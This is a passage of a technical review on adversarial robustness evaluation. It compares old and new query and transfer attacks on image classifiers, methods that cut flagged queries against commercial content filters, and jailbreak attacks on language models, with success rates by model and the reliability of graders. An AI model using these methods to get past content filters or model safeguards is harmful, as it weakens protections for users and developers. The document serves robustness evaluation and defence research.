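They conclude that leaving DI on with a defended surrogate makes the model under test look more robust than it is, but their largest effects come from undefended targets. With one adversarially trained surrogate on CIFAR-10, DI lowered attack success by 6.8 points against an ordinary target but raised it by 0.1 against a defended one. In *RobustBlack*, which ran both DI and MI from a defended surrogate, DI succeeded more often than MI against a defended ResNet-18 (13.83% to 12.44%) and slightly less often against Swin-L. The case for turning DI off is therefore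 weaker when the target is defended too. An evaluator can settle the question for a particular model by running MI with and without DI from both an ordinary surrogate and a defended one, four runs in all.

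## Do newer query attacks make older ones unnecessary?

Query attacks have two lineages. Score-based attacks use the target's confidence scores, while decision-based attacks use only its predicted label. Square, the query attack that did much better than transfer attacks on adversarially trained models, is score-based.

In both lineages, new attacks are mostly presented as needing fewer queries than older ones. This matters to an attacker who pays for each query, but it doesn't necessarily change a robustness estimate. If an old attack breaks an image after 2,000 queries and a new one after 500, an evaluator who allows 10,000 gets the same result from either.

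### From ZOO to Square

ZOO (2017) estimates the gradient by changing one colour value slightly in each direction and comparing the losses:

gⱼ ≈ (L(x + h · eⱼ) − L(x − h · eⱼ)) / 2h

Here eⱼ picks out colour value j, and h is a small number. Each colour value needs two queries, so estimating the full gradient would take 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image.

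NES (2018) instead changes all the values at once, by random amounts uₖ:

g ≈ (1/(n · σ)) · Σₖ L(x + σ · uₖ) · uₖ, for k = 1 to n

The number σ sets the size of the changes. The attacker chooses n, which can be far smaller than the number of colour values, although a small n gives a noisier estimate.

SimBA (2019) picks a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and tries a small step one way, then the other, keeping a step that helps. It doesn't estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) points out that these steps are small and that later ones can't undo a bad one, because all the directions are perpendicular. Other attacks made larger changes, moving each colour value up or down by the full ε, but only in blocks of pixels on a fixed grid. Square Attack also makes full-size changes, but it doesn't use a fixed grid.

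### How Square works

Under L-infinity, Square runs as follows:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel in each stripe by ε at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, it adds either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square, then cuts the total change back to the budget. Within a channel, all the values in the square are now ε above the original, or all ε below it (unless they reach the limits of the colour scale).
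4. It queries the target and keeps the new square only if the loss falls.
5. It returns to step 2 until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

The loss here is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If those scores are 0.60 and 0.30, the loss is 0.30. Square would keep a change that lowered the loss to 0.25 and then discard one that raised it to 0.28. The model misclassifies the input once the loss is below zero.

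The attack shrinks its squares over time. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it halves their area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224×224-pixel image, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

SignHunter (2020) estimates the sign of the gradient for whole groups of pixels at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on ImageNet, Square needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as SignHunter.

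Square can succeed despite gradient masking because it compares the loss at points that are far apart. ZOO and NES estimate the gradient from small changes to the input, so masking can defeat them just as it can defeat white-box gradient attacks. For example, if a defence rounds its confidence scores to one decimal place, a tiny change to one pixel will usually leave the rounded scores the same, and ZOO will measure a gradient of zero. Square changes a whole block of pixels by up to 2ε, which is more likely to change the rounded scores.

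But Square still relies on the scores. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested a defence called AAA, which makes score-based attacks change the image in the wrong direction. It markedly reduced their success rates. AAA defends only against score-based attacks, so an evaluator who had dropped decision-based attacks because they use less information could overestimate the model's robustness.

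### From the Boundary Attack to RayS

A label doesn't show progress until it changes, so decision-based attacks usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move towards the original. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe most of these attacks as versions of one procedure. The attack picks a direction from the original image, finds the distance at which the label changes, and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance.

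The Boundary Attack (2018) adjusts the direction at random and keeps only changes that help. It needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. OPT (2018) estimates a better adjustment:

δ = (1/n) · Σᵢ (d − dᵢ) · rᵢ

Here d is the current distance to the point where the label changes, and dᵢ is the distance after a random adjustment rᵢ. Adjustments that shorten the distance shift δ in their direction. However, OPT needs a binary search to measure each dᵢ. Locating the change of label to one part in a thousand takes about 10 queries, so 100 random adjustments would need about 1,000.

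Sign-OPT (2019) and HopSkipJump (2020) replace each of these searches with a single query that shows only whether the adjustment helps, so the same 100 adjustments take 100 queries. RayS (2020), designed for L-infinity, flips the signs of the changes in a rectangular part of the image instead of estimating a gradient. It uses one query to check whether the flip shortens the distance, and discards the flip if it doesn't.

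### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query attacks, 16 score-based and 13 decision-based. The four settings combined untargeted or targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, with L2 or L-infinity limits on the changes to an image. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 images, one from each class. Untargeted attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks up to 100,000.

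The table lists the best attack of each type on an undefended ResNet-50.

| Feedback | Type of attack | Best attack | Uses a surrogate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Random search | RayS (2020) | No |
| Label only | Gradient estimation | CISA (2022) | Yes |
| Scores | Random search | Square (2020) | No |
| Scores | Gradient estimation | SignHunter (2020) | No |
| Scores | Queries combined with surrogates | MCG (2023) | Yes |

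CISA was the best decision-based attack in all four combinations of goal and norm, with the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries. MCG was the best score-based attack for both goals, with PRGF, another attack that uses surrogates, close behind. The rankings stayed the same across five random samples of ImageNet images. The paper's summary leaves out the CIFAR-10 results, which are on the project's website, so it doesn't show whether the same attacks lead on both datasets.

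These results support using the newest attacks if the threat model includes a surrogate. Among score-based attacks that don't use a surrogate, the best of both types date from 2020.

The average number of queries can be misleading because it counts only successful attacks. Suppose one attack breaks 90 easy images with 100 queries each, and another does the same but also breaks 10 harder images with 5,000 queries each. The second attack's average is 590 queries, compared with 100 for the first, so it looks much less efficient even though it was equally efficient on the easy images and also broke the harder ones.

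The size of the perturbation can also narrow the gap between old and new attacks. At a budget of 1/255, Zheng and colleagues report the same success rate for MCG and Square, 31%, which was the highest of any attack. The tie may be due to rounding, because they also write that MCG and three other attacks with surrogates did better than the rest at every budget. At 32/255, every score-based attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%.

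Defences had a larger effect on the decision-based attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted L-infinity attacks against adversarially trained models and a defence that adds random noise to each input. RayS and SFA, which *RobustBlack* lists as SignFlip, succeeded more than 70% of the time in every case. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA, which build on HopSkipJump and date from 2020 and 2021, reached about 40%. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. An evaluator who kept only the newest attack built on HopSkipJump would have had a much weaker attack than RayS. The discussion of these results doesn't mention CISA, so CISA's lead on the undefended model may not hold against defences. Among score-based attacks, MCG remained the best, with a success rate only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended model.

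Like the transfer benchmarks, BlackboxBench reports averages and not which images each attack broke.

### Giving the older attack the same surrogates

CISA and MCG had surrogate models, while RayS and Square did not. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks, which don't use the target's parameters. It argues that unequal access, like the difference in surrogates here, often makes older attacks look weaker than they are.

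They sort attacks by the attacker's resources:

- what the target returns: no feedback, a label, scores for the top few classes, or scores for all classes
- how far the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

This gives 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attacks for 12 of them. Two attacks from the same lineage can belong to different combinations. The newer attack can't replace the older one for an attacker who lacks the resources it needs.

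Suya and colleagues tested the effect of unequal access by revisiting a comparison from the paper that introduced ODS-RGF (2020). In that comparison, ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose which directions to test with queries, needed fewer queries than Square, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates in a simple way, by first trying transfer examples made on the surrogates and then running Square on the images for which those examples had failed.

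| Attack | Uses surrogates? | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF had needed about half as many queries as Square, but when Square used the same surrogates, it needed less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. This is probably because few images reached the Square stage. An average of 117 queries would result if transfer broke 95% of the images with one query each and Square needed its usual 2,317 for each of the rest. (The real share was probably different, since images that survive transfer may also be harder for Square.) An earlier paper had already proposed combining transfer and query attacks in this way, so the ODS-RGF paper could have included the same comparison.

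Square broke every image in this test even without surrogates, so the newer attack, ODS-RGF, couldn't have lowered the estimate of robust accuracy any further. Its only advantage here was that it needed fewer queries.

Attacks that use more information don't always do better either. Suya and colleagues adapted Square to a target that returns only the score of its top class, and aimed for a particular wrong class with up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack did much better than a version of NES designed for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly outperformed both. An evaluator who chose only among attacks designed for partial scores would have missed SignFlip.

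### Time and flagged queries

Which attack is most efficient also depends on whether you count queries or running time. BayesOpt (2021) uses more computation to choose each query so that it can make fewer of them. Its paper didn't compare it with RayS, which had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. Suya and colleagues ran both attacks on an undefended Inception-v3, with access only to the model's predicted labels. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at low numbers of queries, but RayS did much better when they counted running time instead.

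BayesOpt is slow because it keeps a table of how every query relates to every other. A thousand queries give a table with a million entries, and 10,000 give one with 100 million. When the attacks could use all the scores, Square needed fewer queries and less time than the corresponding version of BayesOpt. However, Square's first query, made before it had received any feedback, succeeded on about 35% of the images, which means much of this test was too easy to distinguish the attacks.

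For an evaluator who has a copy of the model, running time usually matters more than the number of queries. An outside attacker may care more about being caught. A social media site, for example, might ignore thousands of harmless uploads but suspend an account after a few that its filter flags as offensive. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose this measure:

cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

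Here c₀ is the base cost of every query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a query that the filter flags. They measured both counts on an undefended ResNet-50, treating a query as flagged if the model still gave the image its original class. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the median perturbation to 10 under L2 and 8/255 under L-infinity.

| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
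|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Boundary Attack (2018) | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| L2 | OPT (2018) | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| L2 | Sign-OPT (2019) | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump (2020) | 1,752 | 953 |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump (2020) | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| L-infinity | RayS (2020) | 328 | 244 |

The older attacks don't rank higher when only flagged queries count. Under each norm, the order is the same in both columns, so no weighting of the two columns can change it. OPT is the exception to steady progress. It needed more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack, but it introduced the gradient estimate that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump improved.

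The result changes when an attacker redesigns the older attack to avoid flags. In a binary search, about half the queries fall on the flagged side. An attacker can instead start on the unflagged side and move towards the original image in small steps, stopping at the first flag. Finding the boundary to one part in a thousand may take up to 1,000 queries instead of 10, but only one of them is flagged.

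This helps OPT most because it uses 98% of its queries to measure distances, compared with 23% for Sign-OPT and 7% for HopSkipJump. The later attacks need fewer queries because they rely on single-query checks, but those checks can't avoid flags this way. As a result, the redesigned OPT had fewer queries flagged than the ordinary versions of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, even though it made more queries in total.

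Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the newer attacks too. Their version of HopSkipJump made the fewest flagged queries of any L2 attack they tested, 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer than the original, but 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that the redesigned L2 attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The redesigned RayS had a much better tradeoff, with 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original and only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Against a commercial detector of sexual and other unsuitable images, it made 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

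*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) modifies existing decision-based attacks, adapting both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to the attacker's ratio of costs. It reports lower total costs than the redesigned attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues. The method builds on existing attacks, so one that looks outdated by its total number of queries may still be a useful starting point for an attacker with different costs.

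## Do older attacks on language models stop working?

A jailbreak is text that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are adversarial examples too, but they differ from altered images in ways that make old and new attacks harder to compare.

Text has no agreed perturbation budget. An image attack at ε = 8/255 has to leave the photograph looking almost the same, while a jailbreak can replace the request with completely different text, as long as it still gets the answer the attacker wanted. Researchers can't compare two jailbreaks at the same ε, so they have to match something else, such as the number of attempts.

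An attack's success is also harder to measure on a language model than on an image classifier. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model may refuse, answer in full, answer vaguely or write nonsense. Studies produce too many answers for people to read, so most grade them automatically, using a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

Language models also change. Their developers train new versions against known jailbreaks, and sometimes update a model without announcing it. A published image classifier stays the same, so an attack that broke it in 2020 still breaks it now.

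### Fixed texts and rewritten ones

*Do Anything Now* (2023) reports how well jailbreak texts shared online worked on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Texts from the main online communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions. On the November version, about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time, including the ones that had worked best before. That version refused even when the same texts came with a harmless arithmetic problem, so the jailbreak wording probably triggered the refusals, not the request. Three texts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

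A defence that recognises known wording should do little against an attack that writes a new text for each target. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) reports that, on the same three versions of GPT-3.5, hand-written jailbreaks became less effective while an attack that kept rewriting the request maintained a success rate above 80%. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes a test that repeated a set of attacks every two weeks. After one update to GPT-3.5, success rates fell for every attack except PAIR (2023), which uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. Success rates on GPT-4 were more stable.

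### Thirty attacks under one protocol

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write working code for 30 jailbreaks published between October 2023 and December 2025. They ran all 30 on ten models with the same harmful requests and the same grader, GPT-4o. Twenty attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time on six or more models, and 13 reached 70% on six or more.

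Eighteen of the 30 attacks date from 2025, so as few as two of the 20 successful ones could be older. This result therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of old attacks still work. Several of the models are also old. The 30 attacks averaged 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but only 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B.

Fang and colleagues also reproduced each attack in the setting of its original paper. The table shows the average results by publication year for the two most common targets, with the number of attacks in brackets.

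| Published | On GPT-4 | On GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59% (3) | 86% (1) |
| 2024 | 94% (2) | 87% (6) |
| 2025 | 86% (4) | 89% (12) |

On GPT-4, the 2023 attacks did worst, but those from 2024 did better than those from 2025. On GPT-4o, the averages differ by only three points. Most of the groups are small, and researchers chose these settings in the original papers to show their own attacks working, so the table is weak evidence of how an attack's effectiveness changes over time.

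Fang and colleagues argue that small or outdated suites miss newer kinds of attack, and their GPT-5.1 results support this. TAP and DeepInception, both from 2023, succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5.1, while JAIL-CON-CIT, from October 2025, succeeded 94% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the two older attacks would have thought GPT-5.1 was very robust.

But newer attacks don't always do better. AIM, from June 2025, also scored 0% on GPT-5.1, while the older AIR, from October 2024, reached 78%. On GPT-OSS-120B, the newer JAIL-CON-CIT scored 0%, while Mousetrap, from February 2025, reached 82%. Fang and colleagues classify attacks by how they search and how they disguise the request, and JAIL-CON-CIT and Mousetrap match on both. An evaluator who kept only the newest attack of that type would have dropped Mousetrap and missed a serious weakness in GPT-OSS-120B.

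The best way to search also depends on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variants. On GPT-5.1, the random attacks did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8%. Fang and colleagues kept each attack's original settings, so some attacks used far more text per request than others. These unequal budgets may explain part of the ranking, as with transfer attacks on images.

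An old attack can also appear to have stopped working because someone has reimplemented it badly. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built with and without access to the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. For one attack, GTA, the rate was 48.6 percentage points lower without the code.

### Graders and false progress

Papers that introduce jailbreaks often use different graders, as *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a list of seven studies. In the 2023 paper on GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose its text, any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. In the CodeAttack paper, a language model rated how far each answer violated OpenAI's usage policy.

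Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests, and graded the answers in three ways: by checking for refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with a language model that also judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. These are average success rates over the three models:

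| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages (2023) | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (2023) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (2024) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG (2023) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (2023) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (2023) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (2024) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
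| In-context attack (2023) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

PAIR came out a few months after GCG. It scores 25 points higher than GCG when graded by refusal phrases, but six points lower when graded by whether the answers are specific and convincing. Grading by refusal phrases can also hide progress. PAP, which rephrases a request once using persuasion techniques, scores slightly below GCG in the refusal column but 26 points above it in the last column.

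The attack that translates requests into less common languages ranks first with two graders and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers it got from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The last column may be wrong, because they didn't check its grader against human labels, and the language model used as that grader also wrote PAP's texts.

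More attempts can also make an attack look better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. By their strictest definition, half the requests got at least one harmful answer, though the share was 42% in a rough check by hand. None of the eight attacks exceeded 30% on that model with the same grader, but all had far fewer attempts. A new attack that makes many attempts should therefore at least beat repeating the request without a jailbreak.

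Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies for *GuidedBench* and found that the most common way to grade answers was to check for certain keywords. They retested attacks, some with published success rates above 90%, and graded each answer against a list of what it needed to contain. The best attack scored only about 30%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since an answer with half the required points counts as half a success.

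Better graders still make mistakes in both directions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common graders with human labels. In one test set of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, humans labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, classified 85.5% of the 330 answers correctly. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 30 failures as successes and missed about 18 real successes, which gives a success rate of 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels.

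Whether errors raise or lower a result depends on how often the attack really works. If s is the true success rate, f the share of failures that the grader wrongly counts as successes, and m the share of successes it misses, then

reported rate = s · (1 − m) + (1 − s) · f

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives f = 2.3% and m = 23.6% for its automated grading, based on 600 human-labelled answers. With those values, an attack that really succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 39% of the time, and one that never works would appear to succeed 2.3% of the time. On a robust model, where even good attacks succeed only a few percent of the time, errors of this size can make an attack that has stopped working appear to work. The 600 answers weren't a random sample, so the error rates in ordinary use may differ.

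Graders can also create false differences between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes a case in which automated grading made OpenAI's o1 look significantly more robust than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human labels gave 92% and 90%, a gap smaller than one standard error. An evaluator who relied on the automated result could have concluded, without sound evidence, that jailbreaks were becoming less effective.

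### An attack that came back

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on newer models. It tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five language models from different companies judged the answer harmful. TAP extends PAIR's rewriting into a search with several branches, and h4rm3l is a set of fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play.

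| Attack | Published | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | October 2023 | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP | December 2023 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | January 2024 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| h4rm3l | August 2024 | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Of the four attacks, only the newest, h4rm3l, has almost stopped working. In 46,956 attempts on each model, it succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. This fits the pattern from GPT-3.5, because all of h4rm3l's disguises are fixed and some predate its publication.

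PAP had also nearly stopped working on Fable 5, where it succeeded on only 33 of the 7,826 requests. An evaluator might reasonably have dropped it, but it succeeded on 597 of them on Fable 5.1.

An evaluator who used only TAP would have missed some of those successes. In the category of criminal and economic harm, PAP succeeded on 160 requests and TAP on 115, so PAP must have succeeded on at least 45 that TAP missed. The same reasoning adds one request in each of two other categories. Dropping PAP would have lowered the measured share of requests on which an attack succeeded by at least 0.6 percentage points, and possibly by as much as 7.63.

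The increase may not be entirely due to the model. A newer language model wrote the attack texts for Fable 5.1, and Franco didn't rerun Fable 5 with it. He argues that better writing should have helped all the attacks about equally, whereas PAP's success rate rose 18-fold and TAP's less than doubled. But PAP gets only one try at each text, while TAP can correct a weak one, so PAP may benefit more from better writing. Franco is confident only about the direction of the change.

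Lenient grading doesn't explain the increase. Fable 5 had the lowest combined rate whether Franco required one vote out of five or all five. Fable 5.1's rate was 2.2 times as high as Fable 5's when one vote was enough and 5 times as high when all five were required. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Opus 4.8 did slightly worse when one or two votes were enough.

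TAP's success rate was lower on Fable 5 because the model returned more empty responses. It did so for 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. TAP could therefore become more successful again on a later version that replies more often. PAP was weaker on Fable 5 even when the model replied, succeeding on only 0.7% of those requests.

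In the same data, an older attack, PAIR, found failures that its successor, TAP, missed. On cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded 134 times and TAP 83 times, so at least 51 of PAIR's successes were on requests where TAP failed. PAIR had up to 12 rounds of rewriting in eight parallel searches, while TAP had three rounds, so the difference may come from the search budget rather than the method.

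PAIR would have looked far stronger without the panel of five graders. Franco's figures imply that the quick scorer used during the attacks flagged about 49% of PAIR's attempts on Opus 4.8 as successes, compared with 16% of TAP's. The panel rejected most of PAIR's flagged attempts, which left TAP slightly ahead.

PAP's return shows that an attack can stop working on one model without being superseded. PAP added almost nothing to the evaluation of Fable 5, but that result was little guide to how it would perform on the next version. Some attacks can start to work even when a system becomes more robust overall. In *JevBreak* (2026), 107 attacks broke only the older version of an automated decision system and 57 broke only the newer one.

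An evaluator can therefore drop a failed attack from the full test of one model but should try it again on the next model. A small sample of requests may be enough for this retry. If PAP succeeds on 7.63% of requests, 38 random requests give a 95% chance of at least one success. That is few enough for a person to read any answers that the grader flags.

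## Can the newest attack of each lineage stand for the rest?

Zhao and colleagues published results for 23 transfer attacks, which allow a direct test. The newest attacks in their five categories are PI (2021), Admix (2021), NAA (2022), DSM (2023) and BIA (2022). If these can stand for the rest, the best of the five should do about as well on each target as the best of all 23.

### The five newest attacks against all 23

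The table was calculated from the published success rates, and Zhao and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves. The surrogate is ResNet-50 and the budget is 16/255. Each figure is the highest success rate of any single attack in the group. The highest rate among 23 attacks can never be lower than the highest among five of them, so the table also includes the oldest attack in each category (MI, DI, TAP, SGM and GAP) as a control. The second column shows how often the target is wrong without any attack, because those errors count as successes too.

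| Target | Errors without an attack | Five oldest | Five newest | All 23 | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 99.6% | GAPF (2021) |
| VGG-19 | 0% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 99.6% | GAPF (2021) |
| Inception-v3 | 0% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 99.2% | GAPF (2021) |
| ViT | 5.3% | 36.9% | 55.0% | 82.1% | CDA (2019) |
| NRP | 9.8% | 83.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% | PI (2021) |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 21.4% | 29.2% | 69.4% | RFA (2021) |
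| AT | 22.2% | 22.9% | 25.3% | 62.0% | RFA (2021) |
| FD | 18.6% | 19.5% | 22.2% | 53.4% | RFA (2021) |
| AT2 | 23.0% | 64.9% | 66.7% | 87.3% | RFA (2021) |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 85.5% | 94.9% | 99.3% | GAPF (2021) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 0% | 80% | 88% | 94% | GAPF (2021) |

The first four targets are undefended. NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. AT and FD are adversarially trained against L-infinity changes, and AT2 against L2 changes. PubDef is trained on transfer examples from 24 public models. Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service, which Zhao and colleagues tested with only 100 images per attack. The table omits four defences, on which the five newest attacks all reached at least 98.7%.

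The newest five attacks beat the oldest five on nine of the 11 targets, but the best attack is usually neither the oldest nor the newest in its category. An evaluator who ran only the newest five would put DiffPure's robust accuracy at 70.8%, even though RFA alone lowers it to 30.6%.

The AT model misclassifies 22.2% of untouched images. The newest attacks raise that error rate by only about three percentage points, while RFA raises it by about 40. An evaluator who ran only the newest attacks would therefore conclude that transfer attacks hardly affect the model.

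RFA works because its surrogate is adversarially trained. *RobustBlack* also found that defended surrogates help against defended targets. RFA's results on undefended models were mixed. Its 73.3% success rate on the vision transformer was second only to CDA's, but its 77.7% on DenseNet-121 was slightly below plain PGD's. A second version, RFA2, reached 99.1% on DenseNet-121 but only 24.8% on AT. An evaluator who chose between the two versions by their results on the undefended convolutional networks would have picked the one that does worse on AT.

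RFA's lead is less certain because Zhao and colleagues say that RFA uses a norm bound twice as large as the one in AT and FD. They set the same 16/255 budget for every attack, so they probably mean the bound used to train RFA's surrogate, but they don't say so. Without RFA, the best rate on AT would be CDA's 26.0%, and the newest five would lose almost nothing there. The loss would still be large on DiffPure, where CDA reaches 62.0%.

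### How far average rates can go

These are average success rates, not the per-example worst case. The five newest attacks might break different images and together do much better than the best of them. For AT, the averages still set a rough limit. The five attacks exceed the model's ordinary error rate by 0.6, 0.5, 2.6, 0.5 and 3.1 points. Even if no two of them broke the same image, they would add 7.3 points to the 22.2%, for a total of 29.5%. That is less than half of RFA's rate. (The calculation assumes that attacks rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one.)

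For DiffPure, the same sum gives 65.4%, close to RFA's 69.4%. For the vision transformer, the sum exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. On those targets, the real loss from running only the newest attacks could be much smaller than the table suggests.

The categories are also broader than strict lineages. DSM trains its surrogate with softened labels, a method largely unrelated to RFA's adversarial training, so it is not a new version of RFA. MI, NI and PI are a fairer test because each modifies the one before. PI has the highest rate of the three on nine of the 15 targets, ties on two and trails on the other four, mostly by small margins. But even in a strict lineage, the newest attack can be clearly weaker against a particular defence. Against HGD, another defence that removes perturbations, PI reached 81.3% and NI 88.2%.

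### Why the best attack changes with the defence

NRP and DiffPure have nearly opposite weaknesses. CDA succeeded 3.9% of the time against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure. PI succeeded 93.3% of the time against NRP and 20.4% against DiffPure.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how each defence cleans images. NRP's designers trained it on perturbations that form large, smooth patterns, the kind that CDA and other generative attacks produce. It removes those well but leaves much of the fine-grained noise from attacks such as PI. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it. This also removes fine-grained perturbations but leaves large patterns in the image.

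A defence can look strong because the attacks in the test resemble the ones it learned to remove. The DiffPure paper reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training, but transfer attacks often broke the defence, even though they use much less information about the target. Zhao and colleagues advise researchers to examine each attack within its category before combining attacks, and not to use only the new ones.

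### Grouping attacks by their effects

If publication date and category are poor guides to choosing attacks, an evaluator might group attacks that behave alike and run one from each group. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2024) tested whether such groups exist.

They ran 12 attacks with many settings, which they count as 222 attack sets, on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10. That gave 22,200 altered images for each of two classifiers, a 12-layer convolutional network called ConvNet12 and a ResNet50. One attack, CW, was too slow to run on ResNet50. The settings they list for the 12 attacks add up to 279, not 222. The number 222 may come from *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a forerunner that also reports 222 but covers ten attacks and only ConvNet12.

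The study used 12 measures of how each altered image differed from the original. Four were the usual norms, and eight came from research on image quality, including some that take the position of the changed pixels into account. The study also recorded whether each image fooled the classifier and whether two detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, flagged it. MagNet rebuilds each image with a network trained on normal images and flags those it rebuilds badly. Feature Squeezing flags an image if simplifying it changes the classifier's output too much.

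Two attacks belonged together only if they passed three tests:

- Their images fell into the same clusters on the 12 measures.
- A model trained on one attack's images could predict which of the other's would fool the classifier.
- A model trained on one attack's images could predict which of the other's the detectors would flag.

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump were the only pair for which detection of each attack predicted detection of the other on both classifiers. Both are decision-based attacks that work in much the same way. On ConvNet12, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On ResNet50, they fell to 0.23 and 0.41.

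FGSM and BIM were less reliable guides to each other. Each attack's success was easy to predict from the other's on both classifiers, but the correlations for detection were 0.12 and 0.004 on ConvNet12, compared with 0.60 and 0.50 on ResNet50. PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random start, yet it was almost no help in predicting BIM's detection. The 2018 attack Elastic Net clustered with the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on ConvNet12, though its formula gives no reason to expect that.

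The detection rates show what an evaluator could lose by trusting similar formulas. These appear to be the rates for ConvNet12:

| Attack | Success rate | Flagged by MagNet | Flagged by Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (2015) | 70% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| BIM (2016) | 88% | 63.0% | 65% |
| PGD (2018) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| CW (2017) | 99% | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Elastic Net (2018) | 100% | 10.0% | 2.3% |

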